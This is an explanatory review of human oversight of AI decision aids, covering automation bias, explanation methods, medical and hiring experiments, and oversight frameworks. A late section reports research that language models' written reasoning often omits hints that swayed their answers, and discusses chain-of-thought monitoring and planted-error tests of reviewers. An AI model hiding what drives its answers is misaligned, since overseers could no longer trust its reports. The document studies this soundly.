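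Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts a task that fitted their work. Three other studies also did this and found the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that some participants accepted wrong advice because they had little reason to check it.

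Even a conscientious expert can lose concentration. People watching for a signal become less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, a well-documented pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. At 40 scans a shift, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time gives a radiologist one wrong output every two or three shifts. If she catches half, she makes a useful correction about once a week. The vineyard robot's operator may watch for days without needing to intervene.

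The EDPS describes a 2018 case in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators criticised the driver for being distracted and Uber for a system that did too little to detect or prevent the distraction.

The rarity of errors would cause overseers to miss some of them even if their attention never lapsed. The best criterion for overriding a tool becomes stricter as its errors become rarer, so an overseer who has learned that the tool is nearly always right has good reason to demand strong evidence before overriding it. Some of the errors she then lets through result from this sensible policy and not from carelessness, but an investigator who examines only the missed case cannot tell which was the cause.

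The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The EDPS cites aviation research in which urgency worsened automation bias, while *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Production targets can also weaken review, even when individual cases have no deadline. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with welfare claims and issued debt notices, managers prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees who were supposed to review the notices passed them on without a proper check.

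The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the machine takes more into account than a person can follow in real time, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The operator also has to do whatever the designers could not automate, which may be the hardest part of the job, and gets less practice at it. Concern about such deskilling has since spread to medicine, including colonoscopy.

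Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the overseer has no evidence of her own, as with the tool that predicts next year's bleeds, and weaker when her mistakes differ from the machine's. A radiologist may be less accurate than the CT tool on average and still immediately recognise after-effects of surgery that the tool misreads. Effective oversight depends on her accuracy in the cases where the tool fails, which her average accuracy does not measure.

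### Why people override correct outputs

Research on decision aids used to concentrate on people who trusted faulty systems. Rieger and colleagues (2025) argue that when aids are highly reliable, the more common problem is that people reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* presents this argument for general readers. In one study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. Radiologists who used such systems did better than they would have alone, but worse than the system.

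The article gives several reasons why people override reliable systems too readily. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and merely approving the machine's answer feels wrong to them. They underestimate how accurate the system is, even after seeing the figures. They also dismiss advice more readily when they think it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a person. When a system is rarely wrong, even a few mistaken overrides can outweigh the errors a person catches. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and an overseer catches half of its errors, she reduces its accuracy if she overrides more than about 0.5% of its correct outputs.

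The same person can show both automation bias and excessive overriding. An overseer who catches 30% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs has a *d′* of only about 0.76, which means she is poor at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Telling her to trust the system more would reduce the false overrides but let more errors through, and telling her to trust it less would have the reverse effect. To reduce both kinds of mistake, she needs better evidence about which outputs are wrong.

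### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs among the errors that overseers should detect, but to detect them, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Unfairness may also be undetectable in a single case, because a rejected job applicant could be the victim of discrimination or simply the weaker candidate.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would counteract a biased system. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, to represent repaying a bank.

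The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither and were less accurate, at 84.5% against about 91.5%.

In one study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

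The warning did not make participants more sceptical, since they followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one. Professionals without AI had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, choices shifted against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic model still moved their choices in a discriminatory direction, so an overseer can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias.

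The experiment is weaker evidence about people whose assigned task is to prevent discrimination. Participants earned money according to how well their chosen applicant had performed, not for choosing fairly. The discriminatory model was also the more accurate one, so discounting its advice could have cost them money. These incentives are realistic in one respect, because employers and banks also reward performance. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, participants had the causal power to choose differently and had been warned about the risk, but their intentions did not fit the role of an overseer.

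### Which remedies work?

Making people decide before they see the system's answer can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A radiologist who has already written down "bleed" is less likely to overlook it because the tool marks the scan "clear", and if they disagree, she knows where to look again. But the method takes more time and requires a person who can do the task unaided. It may also make her cling to her first answer. If the tool outperforms her, that would lower accuracy unless she re-examines the scan when they disagree.

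Training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a possible mitigation, can give people a more accurate idea of when a system fails. Some experimental evidence from personnel selection supports this. People given information about the system's errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, while telling people they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. General accuracy figures seem less useful, since people underestimate reliable systems even after seeing the figures. A radiologist probably learns more from examples of scans the tool gets wrong, which can raise her sensitivity as well as change her trust in the tool.

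She also needs to find out whether her overrides were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no such feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The proposal is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

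Organisations can also plant errors and count how many the overseer catches. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for the review of AI agents' work inside AI companies, measuring the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. American clinical laboratories offer a precedent, since they must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients or face sanctions.

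Planting errors lets a hospital measure a radiologist's hit rate within a reasonable time. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, she would have to read about 5,000 scans to encounter 50 natural errors. The hospital could plant 50 in a few weeks, as long as it withdrew any she missed before they affected a patient. The estimate would still be rough, because if she caught 25 of the 50, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones, or the test will measure how well she catches a different kind of error.

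It is less certain that planting errors makes people better overseers. It may keep them attentive and so raise their sensitivity, but it may also just make them suspicious. Suppose the overseer with a *d′* of 1.64 responds by lowering her criterion to 1. In 1,000 real outputs with 10 errors, she would now correct about 7 errors instead of 5, and spoil about 157 correct outputs instead of 50. Her score on the planted errors would rise, but her oversight would be worse, even if each correction were worth ten spoiled outputs. A hospital that plants errors should therefore also have a second reader check her overrides.

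Another approach is to show people fewer outputs, chosen so that a larger share of them are wrong. In-Mind's article on reliable aids suggests that a system could decide the cases it is confident about and refer the others to a person. Suppose the 50 least certain of 1,000 outputs contain 8 of the 10 errors. The overseer with *h* = 50% and *f* = 5% would correct 4 errors and make about 2 right outputs wrong, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would leave nearly 45 fewer correct answers than no review. But the other 2 errors would reach patients unreviewed, and the number could be much higher if the system's confidence is misleading. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot reliably recognise the limits of their abilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand the case to a person unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

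## Does explaining an opaque system help people oversee it?

An overseer needs good evidence about which outputs are wrong, and explanations could supply it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and information about uncertainty. Both would improve what Sterz and colleagues call the overseer's epistemic access. Experiments have had conflicting results, partly because different kinds of explanation answer different questions.

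### What the main aids show

The nine-parameter network that flags head scans illustrates these differences. Its score equals the total brightness of the two patches when that total is at most 1, and 2 minus the total when it is higher. If the left patch has a brightness of 0.8 and the right patch 0.6, the total is 1.4 and the score is 0.6. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the tool flags the scan.

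A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest method, according to *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021), uses the gradient, which measures how the score changes when a part of the image becomes slightly brighter. Here the gradient is −1 for both patches, so a heatmap that displays only the size of the effect colours them equally. A scan with two patches of 0.3 would produce the same heatmap, although the gradient there is +1. The radiologist learns where to look, but not whether brightness there counted for or against a bleed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* notes that Grad-CAM, a method common in medical imaging, produces coarser maps.

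Feature weights divide the score among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Starting from two dark patches, the left patch adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its weight is 0.4. The right patch adds 0.6 if it comes first and subtracts 0.2 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.2. The weights correctly sum to the score. But a radiologist who saw +0.4 and +0.2 would conclude that brighter patches make a flag more likely, when for this scan they make it less likely. The weights correctly compare the scan with a dark one, but they don't predict the effect of a small change. Such weights are easier to read when the inputs have names, as in a vineyard disease warning that lists humidity and temperature.

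An aid can also retrieve similar past cases with known diagnoses, for the overseer to compare with the current one. The usefulness of this comparison depends greatly on how the aid selects the cases. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the aid showed only images whose label matched the AI's prediction, so participants never saw a similar case that contradicted it.

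A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output. The tool would not have flagged the example scan if the left patch's brightness had been 0.9 instead of 0.8. A radiologist would find this odd, because fresh blood is bright and a brighter patch should not remove the suspicion of bleeding. The counterfactual exposes the network's fault more directly than the other aids do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those measures do not show that people caught more errors.

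Finally, a confidence estimate gives the probability that the output is right. It is calibrated if about 80% of all outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right. The example's score of 0.6 is not a probability, and a developer would have to compare many scores with confirmed diagnoses to turn it into one. With a calibrated estimate, the overseer can see which outputs most need checking, but not what to look for. The estimate may stop being calibrated when a hospital's scanners or patients change.

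### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on. It is persuasive if it makes people more willing to accept the output. The two can come apart, and only some explanations help an overseer distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the condition:

odds that the output is right, after reading = odds before × *P*(explanation | right) / *P*(explanation | wrong)

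Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, so the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. If it produces a convincing explanation for 90% of its right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones, the ratio of those two rates is 1, and a convincing explanation should not change the user's trust. If only 30% of wrong outputs come with a convincing explanation, the ratio is 3, and a convincing explanation raises the probability that the output is right to 96%. An unconvincing explanation is even more informative, because it lowers the probability to 56% and gives the user a good reason to check.

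Xu and colleagues' experiment included explanations whose ratio was probably close to 1. One model classified photographs of skin, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, was given the verdict and wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, a recognised warning sign of melanoma. The explanation supported the verdict but did not describe how the classifier had reached it.

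*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that when the AI was wrong, even explanations that were correct about the patient misled people into agreeing with it. Explanations improved performance when their quality matched the output's, so that a bad output came with a visibly bad explanation.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Some of the favourable evidence comes from experiments in which the advice was always right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, but this was not statistically significant. The results suggest that marks help non-specialists find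 what a correct diagnosis refers to, but the experiment did not test whether the physicians would have rejected a wrong one.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanatory heatmaps. The researchers also trained biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. These lowered accuracy to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

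The heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This revealed the model's fault but did not help the clinicians recover from its bad advice. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased, so many may not have treated a strange heatmap as a warning. US guidance asks developers to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, and this result weakens the hope that such a review will help them catch bad advice.

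People also miss contradictions between an AI's advice and its explanation when spotting them takes no medical knowledge. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees, who judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job. A quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Two experiments highlighted the words in each CV that supposedly mattered most to the AI, but this had no significant effect on performance in either, even without a time limit. Another experiment showed a bar for each criterion, which was green if the applicant fully met it. If all the bars were green and the AI still rejected the applicant, the advice was probably wrong. But the bars did not significantly improve performance, and they made participants more confident when the advice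 was wrong.

Telling people where a system fails has a similar difficulty. In *Be Careful What You Explain* (Rieger et al., 2023), participants estimated the share of bacteria in simulated medical images. The AI's advice was always right except for one colour of bacteria, for which it was right half the time. Participants who knew about this weakness followed the advice more closely for the other colours, as they should. For the unreliable colour, they departed from the advice more than uninformed participants did, but only when it was right. Knowing that the advice for this colour was unreliable did not help them recognise when it was wrong.

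The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a factory experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score, and half also saw a heatmap explaining it. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless items, was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without them in the factory, and 83.8% and 79.1% among the radiologists. Neither the workers nor the radiologists took longer with heatmaps.

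The override rates show that the two groups improved in different ways. The last column gives a rough *d′*, the measure of how well people distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, calculated from the average rates:

| Group | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
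| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 |

With heatmaps, the factory workers became much better at telling when the AI was wrong, while the radiologists mainly became more willing to agree with it. This raised the radiologists' accuracy because they had been rejecting so many correct outputs, but they also accepted more wrong ones. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone.

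Fluent text can have a similar effect on people with no training. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. A bare prediction with a confidence figure raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong. Because the AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images, the written explanations improved accuracy more overall. If the effects stayed the same, a bare prediction would result in higher accuracy than a written explanation once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

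The same project tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, but they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Xu and colleagues attribute the small effect to expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise plays a role.

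### When explanations help

The difficulty of the decision explains much of this pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave 200 people tasks that ranged from easy to very hard. On the easy tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance. The benefit disappeared as tasks became harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may have increased over-reliance.

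A heatmap saves a worker from searching a circuit board for a missing component, and the worker can easily confirm the fault by looking. A faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous even after a heatmap highlights it. In the biased-model experiment, clinicians also had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was using the wrong evidence. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped lay people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. That fits the pattern, since reports already describe the findings in words.

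Explanations also add less when the prediction alone has already produced most of the improvement. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### Three alternatives

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can follow, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that does not match an opaque model perfectly is sometimes wrong about what the model does, and one that did match perfectly could replace the model. One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. The rules predict another arrest for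 men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts.

Holzinger replies that following Rudin's advice would mean giving up the methods that perform best. Rudin denies a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, and weaker for images, where the inputs are pixels. Even a model that overseers can follow may not help them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

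Interpretable models may be more useful to people who check a system before or between uses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous. Developers spotted the problem because they could read the rules the program had learned.

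In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London gives priority to tested accuracy over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting plausible explanations over trials. On his view, a hospital should ask whether the CT tool has proved accurate for the task it will perform. The asthma case counts against relying on accuracy in old records, but London could answer that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. A harder problem is that hospitals change while a drug's chemistry does not, so hospitals would have to keep repeating the tests. Validation is a good basis for systemic oversight and for deciding whether to use a system, but it gives little help in judging a single scan.

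In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposes "evaluative AI". The system helps a person examine several hypotheses by presenting evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. A radiologist who suspected a bleed could ask what supports that reading and what suggests calcification instead. This avoids anchoring her on one answer, but it takes time and requires someone able to weigh the evidence. It also depends on a person making the decision, so it suits the CT tool better than a vineyard robot that has to act before anyone could compare hypotheses.

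Showing people several possibilities is not enough to stop them from accepting a wrong one. In an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), some radiologists saw a language model's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The experiment did not test Miller's full proposal, because the list gave reasons for each diagnosis but not the evidence against it.

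### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. An overseer can compare individual claims in these steps with the case. If a step refers to a mass in the left lung and the scan shows it in the right, she has found an error.

Spitzer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations with 101 radiologists and 20 published cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning helps doctors identify errors. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about 30% of the time in both groups. The model was also correct slightly more often when it gave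 step-by-step reasoning (80% against 75%). In an analysis of only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers.

A language model's explanation of its answer can also be an incomplete account of how it computed that answer. The model produces each word through a large numerical calculation, and nothing guarantees that the words describe the calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

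Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other models may do better or worse.

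Omissions may be less common in harder tasks. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently difficult problems a model has to use its written steps as working memory, so some of the computation passes through the text. They warn that new training methods could change this. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision and then give little help in verifying its reasoning. An overseer can reasonably treat a false step as a warning, but a flawless text should reassure her much less, because a model can also write one for a wrong answer.

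### Making an output cheaper to check than to redo

If checking an output takes as long as doing the task, the overseer gains only a second opinion from the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, reports this problem in a study where psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at so that they could direct their attention.

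Let *r* be the time it takes to do the task from scratch, *k* the time to check an output, and *q* the share of outputs that the overseer redoes after checking. Checking saves time if:

*k* + *q·r* < *r*

Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to read a head scan and one minute to examine a region that the tool's heatmap has marked as a bleed. If she then rereads one in ten of the marked scans in full, she spends an average of 1.5 minutes on each. When the tool reports that a scan is clear, she has no region to examine and must read the whole scan to be sure that it missed nothing. A heatmap therefore makes false alarms quicker to catch but does little about missed bleeds, which are usually the worse error.

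For positive findings, an interface should place each claim next to the original data that could refute it. The radiologist should see the marked region on the unaltered scan, and the vineyard robot's operator should see the camera image of the leaf for which the robot chose a dose. For negative findings, the interface could show calibrated confidence, the tool's record on similar patients, and any known weakness that applies, such as poorer performance on patients who have had surgery. The radiologist can then reserve full readings for the scans where the tool is most likely to have missed something. If the interface shows similar past cases, it should include some with a different diagnosis.

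In Cecil and colleagues' experiment, people often did not benefit from a display that could reveal a mismatch between the criteria and the verdict. Software could detect that mismatch and prompt the recruiter to resolve it.

Xu and colleagues' experiments also support having people decide before they see the AI's answer, since showing its suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. Deciding first removes the time saved by using the AI, so it makes most sense for high-stakes or doubtful cases. A plain warning takes much less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in a simulated diagnosis task, although the warning in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending study had no such effect.

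Before adopting any of these displays, a hospital can plant errors in the tool's outputs and compare how often overseers override right and wrong outputs with and without the display. The display helps them detect errors if they override more of the wrong outputs but no more of the right ones. If they accept more of both, the display has made the tool more persuasive without helping them detect its errors.

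## Which frameworks for oversight have been proposed?

A better display can inform an overseer better, but a hospital still has to decide who looks at it, how much time they have and what they may do about a wrong output. Several writers have proposed frameworks for making these decisions, and many call their approach human-centred.

The term "human-centred" goes back in computing to the 1980s, when most computers served experts and designers began to argue for fitting them to ordinary users. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Wei Xu (2026) takes it to mean that AI systems should augment people rather than replace or harm them, and that people should keep the final authority. Xu adds that improving single systems is not enough if the organisations and society around them work against the same aims. These principles rule out some designs, such as a vineyard robot that nobody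 can stop, but they don't specify who may suspend the CT tool or on what evidence.

### High automation with high human control

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels run along a single line from human control to automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this line misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and illustrates the four combinations with devices that give hospital patients pain relief:

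| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total. | The patient squeezes a trigger and the pump chooses a safe dose from data about the patient and the illness. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose. | The pump chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, which do not measure how much pain the patient feels. |

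Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex tasks that designers do not yet understand well. He makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which act too fast for anyone to intervene and so need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers, for example, believed that an automatic flight control system on the 737 MAX could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. A lock guards against excessive human control by preventing pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the plane is on the ground.

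High control and high automation can coexist because they often concern different decisions. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment while the phone sets the focus, and the photographer can tap the screen if the phone focuses on the wrong object. Similarly, a grower can set the vineyard robot's boundaries and wind limit and stop it at any time, while the robot steers itself. For any single decision, though, more automation still leaves less human control. Either the patient or the pump determines the size of a dose, and a patient with the most advanced pump arguably has less control over it than a patient with a plain trigger.

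Shneiderman offers no way to measure human control, but calls for research on objective measures. Without them, a manufacturer can claim high human control for almost any product with a stop button. Shneiderman also acknowledges that deskilling and the difficulty of staying vigilant remain unsolved.

### Control on paper

People may have authority over a system but be unable to exercise it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader could react. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that a person "in the loop" may receive information, as when colleagues keep someone in the loop, or may be able to change what the system does, as in a control loop. If the vineyard robot's operator can see its position on a tablet but her stop command takes a minute to arrive, she is informed but can't control the robot in time.

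Organisations can also discourage people from using a control that works. The EDPS describes a system that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

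In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that the vast majority of the evidence shows that people cannot provide the oversight such policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage that algorithms cause.

Much, but not all, of the experimental evidence supports Green. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, factory workers with heatmaps overrode 97% of the wrong outputs. People can therefore oversee some systems well, but the objection still implies that an organisation should not count oversight as a safeguard until it has measured how well its own overseers perform.

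### A layered framework

Gaube and colleagues describe in more detail what an organisation has to arrange. They propose a task layer and an oversight layer with corresponding parts. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer consists of the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers and their own organisation. Overseers watch the whole task layer, not only the model. For example, if radiologists have stopped looking closely at scans that the CT tool marks as clear, the problem is how they work, and retraining the model would not fix it.

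Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight differ in what the overseer can see and change. Suppose an AI tool that detects bleeds on scans starts missing 10% of them instead of 5%. A radiologist overseeing the tool in real time, who sees 20 bleeds a month, would expect it to miss two instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. A safety team responsible for systemic oversight, which follows 1,000 bleeds across several hospitals, would expect 100 misses instead of 50, too large a rise to be chance. The team can have the model retrained, or change the interface, staff training or working arrangements. A compliance officer checks whether the tool's use and oversight meet regulations and contracts, and can require changes if they do not.

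Each kind of oversight follows a cycle of four steps. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do and, if necessary, intervene. They then monitor the effects. They can also pass a problem on to others. For example, a radiologist who can correct a report but cannot retrain the model can alert the safety team.

Monitoring succeeds only under three preconditions:

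- Information availability: the relevant cues reach the overseer in time.
- Information detection: she notices them.
- Information interpretation: she judges correctly what they mean.

Intervention has two more:

- Oversight capability: she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation and coordinates with other overseers.
- Intervention feasibility: an action that addresses the risk is available, at an acceptable cost in time, effort and disruption.

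In the CT example, the tool reports a scan as clear although it shows a small bleed. Availability fails if the radiologist's screen shows only the draft report. Detection fails if she has the images but overlooks the bleed, and interpretation fails if she sees it but mistakes it for a calcium deposit. A trainee without permission to change the report lacks the capability to intervene. If the patient has gone home and nobody can reach him, no feasible action remains.

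A failure at any point can let the harm happen, so small weaknesses add up. If each precondition holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all five hold in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). A hospital whose overseers must correct 90% of the tool's misses would need each precondition to hold about 98% of the time.

The three preconditions for monitoring divide what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into steps that a hospital can test separately. For example, it can plant an error and ask the radiologist whether she saw the suspicious region. The scheme is less precise about motives, because it treats willingness as part of capability, along with skill and authority, whereas Sterz and colleagues list fitting intentions as a separate condition. An unwilling overseer and an unskilled one need different remedies, so a hospital should assess the parts of capability separately.

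### The template filled in for the CT tool

To make the framework usable, Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting each layer and fill it in for a head CT tool. In the task layer, the goal is to read each scan accurately and on time and to escalate urgent findings quickly. The tool flags suspected bleeds, reorders the queue and drafts reports. Besides its known weakness with surgery, it performs worse on scans blurred by movement and on images from scanners or patient groups unlike those in its training data. Radiologists decide what the report says and whom to alert. They work under time pressure, with high caseloads and frequent interruptions, and at night the hospital may send scans to an outside company that uses a different AI system.

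The oversight layer has separate entries for each kind of oversight, which this table condenses:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Catch wrong outputs before they harm a patient | Find recurring errors, drift and disruption to the workflow | Enforce device regulation, professional standards and contracts |
| **Overseers** | Radiologists reading the scans | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies |
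| **What they monitor** | The tool's outputs, the scan, earlier scans and the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Audit findings, adverse event reports, patients' legal claims |
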